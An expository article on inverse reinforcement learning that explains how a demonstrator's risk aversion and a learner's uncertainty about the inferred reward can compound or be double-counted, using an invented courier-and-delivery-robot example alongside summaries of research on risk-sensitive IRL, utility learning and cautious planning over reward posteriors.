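# Double-counted caution in systems that learn from risk-averse people

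## The person's caution and the learner's caution

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. A system, the learner, watches a person, the demonstrator, do something such as drive or deliver parcels. It infers a numerical score for outcomes, called the reward, that would explain the demonstrator's choices, and then acts to score well. Caution can enter in two places. The demonstrator may dislike risk, and the learner's model of her may include that dislike. The learner may also be unsure which reward is right, and plan to avoid doing badly if its best guess is wrong. Either kind of caution can be sensible, but together they can make the learner more cautious than the demonstrator.

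Suppose a delivery robot learns its routes from a courier. A shortcut through a busy yard takes 4 minutes and a detour takes 12. The yard carries some chance of damage to the parcels, and the courier minds that damage as much as 20 lost minutes. On a day when the chance is 5% she takes the shortcut, even though she dislikes risk and gives an accident more weight than its probability alone would. The robot has learned how much she dislikes risk, and has it right. It is less sure about the damage: 20 minutes is the likely figure, but 40 is possible, so it plans for 40 to be safe. With both cautions in the sum the shortcut comes out worse than the detour, and the robot drives round. Remove either one and it would have taken the shortcut. (The robot, the courier and the figures are an invented illustration and come from no experiment.)

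### From choices to a posterior

Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of settling on one. It needs a prior, which gives the probabilities before any observation, and a model of how a reward leads to choices. In the standard model, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) also uses, the person picks an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If Q is in minutes and β = 1, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick an option as one that is 3 minutes worse. To get the posterior, the learner multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed choices under that reward, then rescales the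 results to sum to one.

The posterior usually stays spread out. Bajgar and colleagues say this is because demonstrations are few and because several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations there are. Both reasons apply to the courier. Suppose the robot has seen her take the shortcut when the chance of damage was 2% and refuse it at 15%. A damage penalty of 20 minutes fits both choices, and so does a penalty of 40 minutes. The robot's posterior puts probability 0.8 on 20 minutes and 0.2 on 40.

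The decision now involves two uncertainties. Outcome risk is the chance of an accident, which would remain even if the robot knew the courier's reward exactly. Reward uncertainty is the robot's doubt between 20 and 40. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) shows that the same utility curve can penalise either kind of uncertainty, depending on where it is placed in the formula. The curve flattens as returns grow, which makes a planner risk-averse. It penalises outcome risk when applied to the return itself, and the learner's ignorance when applied to the expected return under each model the learner considers possible. The paper deals with uncertainty about a whole model of the environment, of which the reward is one part, but the method also applies to uncertainty about the reward.

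The technical literature calls outcome risk aleatoric and ignorance epistemic, and commonly defines the epistemic part as whatever more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition conflicts with the field's own measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the proof's central example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in another region. No amount of data from the first region provides information about the bit, but one label from the other region reveals it. The courier's robot is in much the same position. If the courier never slips, a thousand more days at 2% will not let the robot distinguish 20 from 40, because she takes the shortcut either way, but one day at 5% would.

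*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues for replacing both terms, because researchers have given them too many meanings. For systems that learn rewards, it is enough to ask whether the uncertainty would remain if the learner knew the reward.

### Putting a number on caution

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The plain average is one such rule, and a person who follows it is risk-neutral. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) model people with a wider class, the coherent risk measures, which range from the average to the worst case. Their leading example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction *a* of cases. When *a* = 1, that fraction includes every case, so CVaR equals the plain average.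 A smaller *a* represents a more cautious person.

Give the courier a tail fraction of 0.2, so that she judges a route by its worst fifth of days. At a 5% chance of damage, the shortcut costs 24 minutes on 5 days in 100 and 4 minutes on the other 95. The worst 20 days are the 5 accidents and 15 ordinary days, and their average is (5 × 24 + 15 × 4) / 20 = 9 minutes. That is less than 12, and she takes the shortcut. In general, accidents with probability p make up a share p/a of the tail. With damage worth d minutes, she values the shortcut at

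4 + (p/a) × d when p is at most a, and 4 + d otherwise.

Her true values throughout are d = 20 and a = 0.2.

| Chance of damage | Average cost of the shortcut | Cost at tail fraction 0.2 | Courier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4 | 6 | shortcut |
| 5% | 5 | 9 | shortcut |
| 8% | 5.6 | 12 | indifferent |
| 10% | 6 | 14 | detour |
| 40% | 12 | 24 | detour |

A risk-neutral courier with the same dislike of damage would keep using the yard until the chance reached 40%, but this courier stops at 8%.

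Her 9 minutes can also be read as an ordinary average under distorted probabilities. Singh and colleagues build their method on a theorem that every coherent risk measure equals such an average, taken under the worst probabilities in some permitted set. For the courier, the distortion raises the probability of damage from 5% to 25%, and 4 + 0.25 × 20 is again 9. The extra weight could instead go on the damage. Up to p = 0.2, d and a affect her valuation only through their ratio d/a, which is 100, so she values the shortcut exactly as a risk-neutral person who put the damage at 100 minutes would. Above p = 0.2, both take the detour. An observer who sees only her choices between these two routes cannot tell which of the two she is.

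Singh and colleagues use alpha for the tail fraction, as above, but *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses it for one minus the tail fraction, with typical values between 0.9 and 1. An alpha of 0.95 in that paper therefore means the worst 5% of cases, or a tail fraction of 0.05. The worst cases are those with the lowest reward.

### Two literatures

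Researchers have mostly studied the two cautions separately. One line of work models the demonstrator's attitude to outcome risk. Singh and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning typically treats people as risk-neutral when they often are not, and they infer the risk attitudes of ten people from their driving in a simulator. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise recovers the parameters of an agent's risk preferences from its behaviour. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) still makes the same objection. In this line of work, a learner succeeds if it predicts or copies the person, including their caution.

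The person's caution can also be of more than one kind. In Ellsberg's experiment, which Singh and colleagues retell, people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour pays, because they dislike not knowing the odds. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes this ambiguity aversion from the wish to avoid the worst outcomes, while the model of Singh and colleagues deliberately covers both. So a demonstrator, like a learner, can be cautious out of ignorance. A learner that copies her caution about unknown odds is still copying her, and this is separate from its own ignorance of her reward.

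The other line of work starts from the learner's uncertainty about the reward. A posterior over rewards does not by itself make a planner cautious. As *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out, planning for the expected score under a distribution of rewards is the same as planning with the mean reward, so the spread has no effect unless the designer adds a penalty for it. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) adds such a penalty for a ground robot. The less often a type of terrain appears in the demonstrations, the more uncertain its reward, and the robot avoids terrain with high uncertainty.

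Bajgar and colleagues give a small example of the same effect, in which nobody is risk-averse. Their learner knows the reward of every tile in a small grid except one, which lies on the quick route to the goal, and it sees a single demonstration that gives little information about that tile. When the learner plans on the posterior mean, crossing the tile scores 8.0 and going around scores 5.2, so it crosses. When it plans on the mean minus two standard deviations, the score for crossing the same tile drops to 2.7, so it goes around.

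A larger test in the same paper shows how far such a cautious estimate can be from the true score. The test used 100 random grids, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. Judged by the worst tenth of the posterior, the best policy scored −4.1 instead of 100. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 tiles, and the best policy does not specifically avoid the others.

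Bajgar and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts on expected reward, and they state that her demonstrations can therefore inform the learner only about that expectation. Their model does not include risk aversion, so if the real person is risk-averse, the learner has to attribute the effects of her aversion to something else.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues explicitly separated the person's caution from the learner's. Of the seven methods in their comparison table, only one assumes a risk-averse expert, two guard against reward uncertainty with a Bayesian criterion, and none does both. Their own method makes the learner cautious, using a planner that trades expected return against CVaR over the posterior. They write that "there is no obvious way to adapt risk-averse IRL" to their setting, since risk-averse IRL deals with chance in the world and aims to match the demonstrator. They do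 not want to match her, because a robust policy might be safer than the demonstrations.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Zhao and Wu still found the two problems treated separately. Their table of earlier work lists Bayesian IRL as modelling a distribution over rewards without inferring a risk-aware policy, and risk-sensitive IRL as inferring a risk-aware policy without modelling a distribution over rewards. Their own method does both, but it doesn't distinguish variation in the payoff from the learner's uncertainty about the reward. In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent chooses between a goal with a reliable payoff and one whose payoff varies, and it picks the reliable goal in 9 runs out of 10. The method then learns a distribution of rewards from those runs. Wu and colleagues introduce this distribution as real variation in the payoff, but they fit it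 as an approximation to a posterior and plan over it with CVaR. A wide distribution could therefore mean that the payoff varies or that the learner has too little data, and the planner penalises both alike.

### Compounding and double counting

The robot that drove round the yard was compounding two cautions. It charged two different uncertainties once each, and the joint result was more cautious than either charge alone. At a 5% chance of damage, its valuations of the shortcut are these:

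| | Average over accidents | Worst fifth over accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 5.2 | 10 |
| Worst fifth of the posterior (damage worth 40) | 6 | 14 |

Only the last figure exceeds the 12 minutes of the detour.

This is not by itself an error, because the courier's dislike of risk is separate from the robot's doubt, which depends on its evidence. If damage really were as bad to her as losing 40 minutes, she would value the shortcut at 14 and would also choose to drive round. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) combines two such cautions on purpose, using a general loss function for chance in the world and a coherent risk measure over the posterior for unknown parameters such as transition probabilities.

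Whether the robot should copy the courier's attitude to risk is a separate choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between AI agents that act as the user's proxy, which should share the user's attitude to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets or limits. Under either model, the robot is still uncertain how bad damage would be for the courier.

One can still object that the detour seems too cautious. By the courier's own valuation, it wastes 3 minutes if damage is worth 20, which has probability 0.8, and saves 2 minutes if damage is worth 40. A designer might well choose a larger tail fraction for the posterior, but the courier's caution and the learner's caution respond to two different risks, both of them real.

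Double counting is the error of counting the same risk, or the same piece of evidence, twice. Suppose a new robot models the courier as risk-neutral and observes that she switches to the detour when the chance of damage reaches 8%. Under that model, 4 + 0.08 × d must equal 12, so the robot estimates that damage is equivalent to 100 minutes. This figure already includes her risk aversion. An engineer who has heard that couriers dislike risk then sets the planner's tail fraction to 0.2. The robot now values the shortcut at 4 + (p/0.2) × 100 and abandons it at 1.6%, one fifth of the chance that the courier accepts. It has counted her risk aversion twice, and neither her preferences nor the conditions in the yard justify the second adjustment.

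Public accounting has a rule against this kind of double counting. Planners tend to underestimate costs, so HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising projects, has them add a general allowance for optimism at the start and reduce it as they identify and prevent specific risks. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives the example of a £100 million project with a £66 million allowance. The planners identify a £30 million risk, spend £10 million to prevent it, and reduce the allowance to £36 million. If they had left the allowance at £66 million, they would still be holding £30 million against a risk they had already paid to prevent.

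More data on these routes can correct the first robot's extra caution but not the second's. If the first robot sees the courier in the yard on a 5% day, it can rule out the 40-minute figure, which removes its extra caution. The second robot could watch her choose between these routes for years and still see her switch at 8%, so under its assumption it would keep concluding that damage sets her back 100 minutes.

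## Inferring a person's risk aversion from what they do

The second robot went wrong because it assumed that the courier was risk-neutral. Risk-sensitive IRL instead estimates her attitude to risk, either together with what she wants or assuming that what she wants is already known. It needs a set of possible attitudes wide enough to include those of real people but narrow enough that a few minutes of behaviour can identify one.

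### Four axioms and a set of probabilities

Singh and colleagues choose from the coherent risk measures. A risk measure ρ is coherent if it satisfies four axioms, which Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999 as conditions for assessing risk rationally. In the table, Z and Z′ are uncertain costs, c is a fixed amount and k is any non-negative number.

| Axiom | Formula | What it means for the courier |
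|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if Z ≤ Z′ in every case, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | She never rates a route as worse if it costs less whatever happens. |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | Three minutes of loading add three minutes to every valuation. |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z) | Counting in seconds instead of minutes changes none of her choices. |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two yards in one trip never seem worse than the same two yards taken separately. |

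Under the fourth axiom, spreading risk can reduce the total. Suppose the courier has to cross two yards in one trip, each with an independent 15% chance of damage. If she values the crossings separately at her tail fraction of 0.2, each comes to 19 minutes, for a total of 38. Valuing the trip as a whole gives 30.25 minutes, because damage rarely happens in both yards on the same trip.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) points out that value at risk, the outcome at which the worst fraction of cases begins, breaks the fourth axiom. With the same fraction of 0.2, value at risk is 4 minutes for each of these yards, because accidents happen on only 15 days in 100 and the worst fraction covers 20. For the trip through both yards it is 28 minutes, because the chance of at least one accident is above 20%.

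The representation theorem gives every coherent risk measure the same form:

ρ(Z) = the maximum, over all q in P, of E_q[Z].

Here q assigns a probability to each outcome, E_q[Z] is the average cost under those probabilities, and P is the set of assignments q that the person takes into account. Singh and colleagues call P the risk envelope. One half of the theorem is easy to check, because an average satisfies all four axioms and the largest of several averages still does. The other half, that every coherent measure has such a set, is the useful one for inference, because the learner can look for the set directly without first guessing a formula for the person's attitude to risk.

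For CVaR with tail fraction a, the envelope contains every q that gives no outcome more than 1/a times its true probability. On a day with a 5% chance of damage, the courier's envelope therefore runs from 0% to the 25% that produces her valuation of 9 minutes. A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only 5%, and the envelope of someone who always plans for the worst runs from 0% to 100%.

The range from 0 to 25% can be read in two ways. The courier may know that the chance is 5% and give accidents extra weight, or she may know only that it is somewhere below 25% and plan for the worst she thinks possible. Singh and colleagues see it as an advantage that one envelope covers both, since a driver is likely to be both risk-averse and unsure of the odds. The drawback is that the same envelope supports two different predictions about what the courier would do if someone told her the true odds.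 Any caution that came from not knowing them would disappear, but the rest would stay.

### How choices narrow the set

Suppose the robot is told that damage counts as 20 minutes and has to infer the courier's envelope for a 5% day. It starts with every probability of damage from 0 to 100% as a candidate. She takes the shortcut instead of the 12-minute detour, so her valuation of the shortcut is at most 12 minutes. If q is the highest probability in her envelope, then 4 + 20q ≤ 12, and the robot can rule out probabilities above 40%. If she still takes the shortcut when the detour takes only 10 minutes, the limit falls to 30%. Further choices of this kind bring it down towards 25%.

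Singh and colleagues do this for continuous choices, such as how hard to brake, and for any finite number of scenarios. They assume that each observed action was the best one available to the person. No slight adjustment to the best action can lower its cost, which limits the probabilities the person could have had in mind. A linear program finds the action's highest expected cost under the remaining probabilities. The person's own valuation of the cost can't exceed this figure, so the method removes all probabilities under which the expected cost would be higher, then repeats the process with the next observation. In a simulated problem with three scenarios, about 20 observations brought the estimated set of probabilities close to the true one.

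The set left after these deletions always contains the person's true envelope, and a larger envelope means a more cautious person. The estimate therefore starts from someone who expects the worst, and more data can only make her look less cautious, so with too little data the learner overstates her caution. The deletions are also permanent. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues warn in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* that if a driver changes from cautious to risk-neutral halfway through, their method will still conclude that the driver is cautious.

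The problem is harder when the learner does not know the costs either. Each condition then contains a cost weight multiplied by a probability, and the linear program can limit only these products. Singh and colleagues sum the products over scenarios to recover the weights and over cost features to recover the probabilities. This is exact only if all the products come from a single list of weights and a single list of probabilities, which the linear program does not enforce. In their simulated test, with three cost features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights still clustered near the true ones.

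### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Majumdar and colleagues tested the approach on people in 2017, using a driving game. Ten participants used a joystick to follow a leading car as closely as they could without passing it. Every two seconds the leading car switched at random to one of five speed settings. The dangerous setting, a sudden slowdown, had a probability of 2.5%, or less than one slowdown a minute on average. Participants knew the five settings but were not told the odds, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next change.

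The timing of the game helped to estimate cost and risk separately. Once the leader has picked a setting, its speed is fixed until the next pick, so how a person drives just afterwards depends only on their costs. Majumdar and colleagues used ordinary IRL to estimate the costs from those stretches, then estimated the risk envelope from how drivers positioned themselves before a change. They used one minute of driving for fitting and another for testing.

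Some participants dropped back shortly before each change and closed up again afterwards, while others stayed close throughout. For eight of the ten, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a model that used the true probabilities and plain averages. In the best case, the error fell by about 30%, from 5.7 to 3.9. The risk-sensitive model's error was slightly higher for one driver who behaved as if risk-neutral (3.9 against 3.4) and much higher for participant 9 (11.6 against 5.6). Participant 9's estimated envelope still covered almost every possible probability, so the model predicted the behaviour of someone who expects nearly the worst. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this participant needed more training data.

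Singh and colleagues moved the game to a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The leader carried on, accelerated or braked with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes with probability 0.1, and chose again every 1.5 seconds. They modelled the drivers as looking two choices ahead. The deletion method becomes intractable at that depth, so they gave the envelope a fixed number of faces and used maximum likelihood to fit the position of each face and the weights on six cost features. The features included getting too close, falling too far behind and accelerating jerkily. With this change, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to contain the true envelope.

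The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten participants, by between 2.6% and 22.0% and by about 11% on average. It predicted relative speed better for nine, by up to 23.1%. These gains come from a minute of driving not used for training. A closer fit to the training minute would be weak evidence, because the risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive one. As the theory predicts, the gains were largest for drivers who appeared more risk-averse. Participant 2, who had the 22.0% gain, kept about six car lengths back, and the fitted envelope put the probability of the leader braking between 0.5 and 0.85. Participant 4 drove about three car lengths behind and had an envelope with no visible distortion, and the two models did about equally well.

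Participant 5 is harder to interpret because this driver often braked early, even though the fitted envelope gave the leader's braking a very low probability and left a wide range for its acceleration. Singh and colleagues attribute the early braking to ambiguity about the leader's acceleration, though it is not obvious why doubt about the leader speeding up would make a driver slow down. The envelope improved the predictions by 13 to 14%, but that does not show that it matches what the driver believed.

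The model also made errors on the cautious side. When the cars were far apart, it sometimes predicted that participant 2 would brake one step earlier, or accelerate less, than the driver actually did. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to an envelope that was still too wide after one minute of data. When the cars were close and the danger was real, the model correctly gave braking a probability of about 0.89.

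Neither version of the game can distinguish drivers' aversion to risk from their aversion to ambiguity. Both papers acknowledge that the setting counts as ambiguous, because participants did not know the odds, and also as risky, because they could learn the odds during practice. In the joystick game, though, participants had little chance to learn how often the leader slowed down.

### A utility function beside the reward

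Under the second axiom, money already earned adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot affect a choice that a person makes afresh with a coherent risk measure. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) begins with an example in which money already earned plausibly does affect the choice. A person can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to accept the gamble if they already have €1000 from an earlier step, and to take the €50 if they have nothing.

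Their model has two separate parts. A reward r describes the task, and an increasing utility function U describes the attitude to risk. The person chooses the plan that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where H is the number of steps. If U is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral. If it flattens as the total grows, the person is risk-averse, and if it steepens, risk-seeking. Because U applies to the total, the best action can depend on what the person has earned so far. This is expected-utility theory, which Singh and colleagues reject as a description of people, partly because it treats known and unknown odds alike.

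Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility function U has no effect on choices in a deterministic environment. Because U is increasing, the plan with the highest reward also has the highest utility when every outcome is certain. Choices made without chance can therefore be used to learn about a person's reward, but not about their attitude to risk. In the joystick game, the drivers' behaviour just after the leader's pick was used in the same way.

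In this framework, a learner might know the reward and infer the utility function, know the utility function and infer the reward, or infer both. Lazzati and Metelli solve only the first problem, which they call utility learning, and leave the joint problem to future work. Even when the reward is known, the demonstrations usually fit many utility functions. The same problem arises with CVaR in the courier example. If the robot knows that damage is worth 20 minutes and has seen her accept the yard at a 2% chance of damage and refuse it at 15%, every tail fraction from 0.05 to 0.375 fits both choices. At a 5% chance of damage, she would refuse the yard if her tail fraction were 0.1 and accept it if it were 0.2.

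Four of their propositions show how much this can matter, each by constructing a case:

- Two utility functions that fit the same demonstrations can have no optimal plan in common once the probabilities in the environment change.
- The same can happen when the reward changes and the probabilities stay as they were.
- A plan can be almost optimal under one of the two functions and fall short by at least 1 under the other, on a scale where a single step earns at most 1.
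- The two functions can differ by 1 in the value they give to the same plan.

These are existence results, and they leave open how often such cases arise. A fifth proposition is more encouraging. If the learner knows the person's optimal plans for every possible reward and every possible set of transition probabilities, only one utility function fits. No one will ever collect such data, but the proposition does imply that the ambiguity comes from watching the person in too few environments. (How to pick informative ones is a matter for a later section.)

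Lazzati and Metelli give one algorithm that tests whether a proposed utility function fits the demonstrations and another that searches for a function that fits. The search algorithm computes the best plan under its current utility function, then compares how often the plan and the person reach each total reward. It lowers the utility of totals that the plan reaches more often, raises the utility of totals that the plan reaches less often, and repeats.

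Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at different points in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, given different earnings so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the earnings. The participants had complete information about the problem, so ignorance of the odds cannot explain this, though it might explain some of the caution in the driving game. The result counts against models in which past earnings do not matter, including the one Singh and colleagues used. It is weaker support for expected utility in particular, because other theories also allow earnings to matter and the participants only said what they would do, with no real stakes. When Lazzati and Metelli ran the search on one participant's answers, it converged fastest with very large step sizes, which they attribute to the many utility functions that fit data from a single environment.

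### Payoffs that vary

Wu and colleagues estimate a distribution of rewards for every action in every situation, with a mean, a spread and, in one version, a skew. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does at least as well on average as the learner's own policy. Wu and colleagues instead require first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that for any level of return, the demonstrator should be no more likely than the learner to fall below it. When fitting, they penalise a reward distribution by how much it violates this condition.

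In Wu and colleagues' method, the designer fixes the risk measure before training instead of inferring it from demonstrations. Most of the experiments use CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.05. They report that the choice of measure makes little difference provided it is not too far from the demonstrator's real attitude to risk, and they name learning it from demonstrations as future work.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method well beyond the small grid. They analysed 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour, for which another team had recorded the animals' dopamine. The mean rewards inferred from behaviour alone correlated at about 0.3 with the dopamine signal, and a skewed distribution matched the signal's shape better than a symmetric one. They also used simulated robots that risked random penalties for running too fast or tilting too far. From ten demonstrations by a risk-averse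 expert, the method scored 3,469 with a running robot, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for a system that only copied the expert's actions. The experts had been trained on CVaR, so the method assumed the right kind of risk attitude. Wu and colleagues claim only to recover a reward distribution compatible with the behaviour and their assumptions, not the one true reward.

### Two people with the same choices

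The attitude to risk that a designer assumes affects the reward the learner infers. When the chance of damage, p, is at most 0.2, the courier and a risk-neutral person who puts damage at 100 minutes both value the shortcut at 4 + 100p minutes. If people make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, as the standard model assumes, the two also make the same mistakes equally often. Above 0.2 their valuations differ, but both still drive round. At a 50% chance, for example, the courier values the shortcut at 24 minutes and the risk-neutral person at 54.

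In Singh and colleagues' terms, the choices determine only the product of a probability and a cost. On a 5% day that product is 0.25 × 20 for the courier and 0.05 × 100 for the risk-neutral person, which is 5 minutes in both cases. Summing the table of products cannot separate the factors here, because damage has a cost for her only when there is an accident, and half of the entries for damage never affect a choice.

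A robot that sees the switch at 8% will therefore infer whatever damage penalty its assumption about her attitude requires:

| Tail fraction the robot assumes | Damage penalty it infers |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 100 minutes |
| 0.5 | 50 minutes |
| 0.2 (the truth) | 20 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10 minutes |

Every row predicts the same choices between these two routes. A robot can overestimate or underestimate her caution, and if it overestimates it, it will infer that she cares about damage half as much as she does. The top row is the standard assumption, which attributes all her caution to the reward.

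The mistake is harmless as long as the robot only copies her choice of route using a plain average, but it matters when the robot applies the inferred reward to a new task. Suppose a parcel is certain to break unless the robot spends 60 minutes repacking it. The courier would let it break, because she considers the damage only as bad as losing 20 minutes. The robot, which puts the damage at 100 minutes, would repack it. The decision involves no chance, so her dislike of risk is irrelevant, but the robot has recorded that dislike as a dislike of damage. If the robot also plans cautiously with the inflated figure, it makes the further error of counting her caution twice.

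Gagne and Dayan found a related confusion in human data when they reanalysed a task in which people made two choices in a row on each of 200 trials, for rewards whose probabilities drifted. They fitted two models to 792 people, one using average values and the other using CVaR with a tail fraction estimated for each person. After a penalty for its extra parameters, the CVaR model was slightly better overall, but it was the better model for only 40.2% of participants. Many of these participants had an estimated tail fraction below 0.2, which indicates strong risk aversion. Once the model allowed for this aversion, they seemed to learn faster and to have a weaker habit of repeating their last choice.

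Gagne and Dayan simulated the choices of an agent that was risk-averse and had no habit of repetition, then fitted the simpler, risk-neutral model to them. The estimated learning rates were too low, and the fit included a habit that the agent did not have. These errors arose because a risk-averse agent avoids options it has seldom tried. In one simulated sequence, a risk-neutral agent abandoned a failing option on trial 10, while the most cautious agent stayed with it until trial 13, a delay that looks like stubbornness or slow learning to an observer.

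These simulations only partly support the courier example. The model had no free reward parameter, so fitting it misattributed the agent's caution to learning rates and habits. The simulations do show that when a model omits caution, fitting it distorts whichever parameters can produce similar behaviour. The agent's caution also included an aversion to unknown odds, because its CVaR covers uncertainty about the reward probabilities.

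The driving study did have free cost weights, but its evidence is mixed. Singh and colleagues report the weights from both fits for two cautious drivers. For participant 5, the risk-neutral fit raised the weight on getting too close from 0.075 to 0.188, as we would expect from the courier example. For participant 2, who looked more cautious, it lowered the same weight from 0.092 to 0.047. Real driving offers many more choices than two routes do, and no adjustment of the costs could make the risk-neutral model reproduce participant 2's behaviour. A designer can at least notice misplaced caution when it leads to bad predictions, which it does not do in the courier example.

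A slightly wrong model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the learner has even slightly wrong transition probabilities, or a slightly wrong value for how strongly the person discounts the future, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. A wrong value for β, the reliability of the person's choices, does no harm by itself.

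Skalse and Abate do not analyse risk attitude, but their result on transition probabilities is closely related. When the chance of damage is 5%, the courier acts as if it were 25%, but a risk-neutral robot interprets her choice as if she had used 5%. In effect, the robot is wrong about the probabilities she is acting on. However, the theorems concern the worst case over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower range of candidate rewards might avoid some of the problems. In the courier example, the robot has only one unknown number to infer, and its estimate is wrong by a factor of five but still treats damage as bad.

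In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) count risk neutrality among the standard assumptions that real people violate. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. Learning the model of behaviour and the reward together from the same data does not easily solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available. In the courier's case, such a learner would favour a risk-neutral person who puts damage at 100 minutes, because that description needs one parameter fewer than the true one.

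## Planning cautiously when the learned reward is uncertain

No matter how a learner handles the person's attitude to risk, it ends up with a posterior over rewards and has to choose an action. Suppose repacking the parcel that is certain to break takes 30 minutes instead of 60. No chance is involved, so any caution comes from the robot's uncertainty about the courier's reward. Its posterior still puts probability 0.8 on damage being worth 20 minutes and 0.2 on 40. The average is 24 minutes, less than the 30 needed to repack, so a robot that plans on the average lets the parcel break.

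The spread of the posterior has no effect on that decision. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w and feature counts φ, then the average score of a plan over the posterior is

E[w · φ] = E[w] · φ,

which is the plan's score under the average weights. A robot that was certain of 24 minutes would do exactly the same. So would a robot that put 0.95 on 20 minutes and 0.05 on 100, although it thinks the damage might be five times as bad as the likely figure.

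A cautious planner replaces the average with a figure that depends on the spread. The common rules give these costs for the broken parcel:

| Rule | 0.8 on 20, 0.2 on 40 | 0.95 on 20, 0.05 on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 24 | 24 |
| CVaR, tail fraction 0.2 | 40 | 40 |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 40 | 59 |
| Worst case | 40 | 100 |

Both robots repack under every rule except the average. For the first robot, repacking saves the courier 10 minutes if damage is worth 40 and wastes 10 if it is worth 20. Averaged over the posterior, it loses 6 minutes, but it protects the courier in the less likely case that damage is worth 40.

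### The worst sampled reward

*Inverse Reward Design* starts with a reward that an engineer has written down, where IRL would start with demonstrations. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and takes into account the environment that the engineer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* models the engineer with

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where w̃ stands for the written weights, w* for the intended weights, and ξ for a route that a robot following w̃ would take in the training environment. An engineer is likely to write a given reward if the behaviour it produces there scores well under the intended one. If the training environment contains no lava, no route there has any lava to count, and every possible weight on lava explains the written reward equally well. The robot's uncertainty about lava stays as wide as it was in the prior.

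One of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as if the engineer had supplied β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, then runs ordinary IRL on them. This gives the same kind of posterior as the courier's, and the robot likewise has to decide what to do with it.

The paper proposes drawing a set of weights from the posterior and planning for the worst of them. The robot can find the worst reward for the whole route, maximising the minimum over w of w · φ(ξ), or it can find the worst reward for each step separately and add up the results. The second method is more conservative because the worst reward may change from one step to the next.

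The difference can change which route the robot takes. Suppose the delivery robot's route crosses gravel and then cobbles, and only two rewards are possible. Under one, gravel counts as 10 extra minutes and cobbles as none, and under the other it is the reverse. The crossing counts as 10 extra minutes either way. A robot that takes the worst case for the whole route gets 10, but one that takes the worst case at each step gets 20, which is wrong under both rewards. The second robot would accept a 15-minute detour to avoid a crossing that counts as 10 minutes under either reward.

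Even so, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in the researchers' comparison. They suspect this is because the posterior was approximated with samples. The whole-route version works only if a single sample contains the worst case for every type of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one bad sample for each type. If they are right, the extra pessimism made up for a crude posterior. Using samples also means that the strength of the caution depends partly on how many the robot draws, because adding samples can lower the minimum but never raise it.

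### Worse than what?

Planning for the worst case requires a common zero point for the candidate reward functions, which a posterior learned from choices does not supply. Choices depend only on differences between options, so adding the same amount to every option's score under one candidate reward function leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This addition does not affect the decision of a planner that uses averages, but it can reverse the decision of one that uses worst cases.

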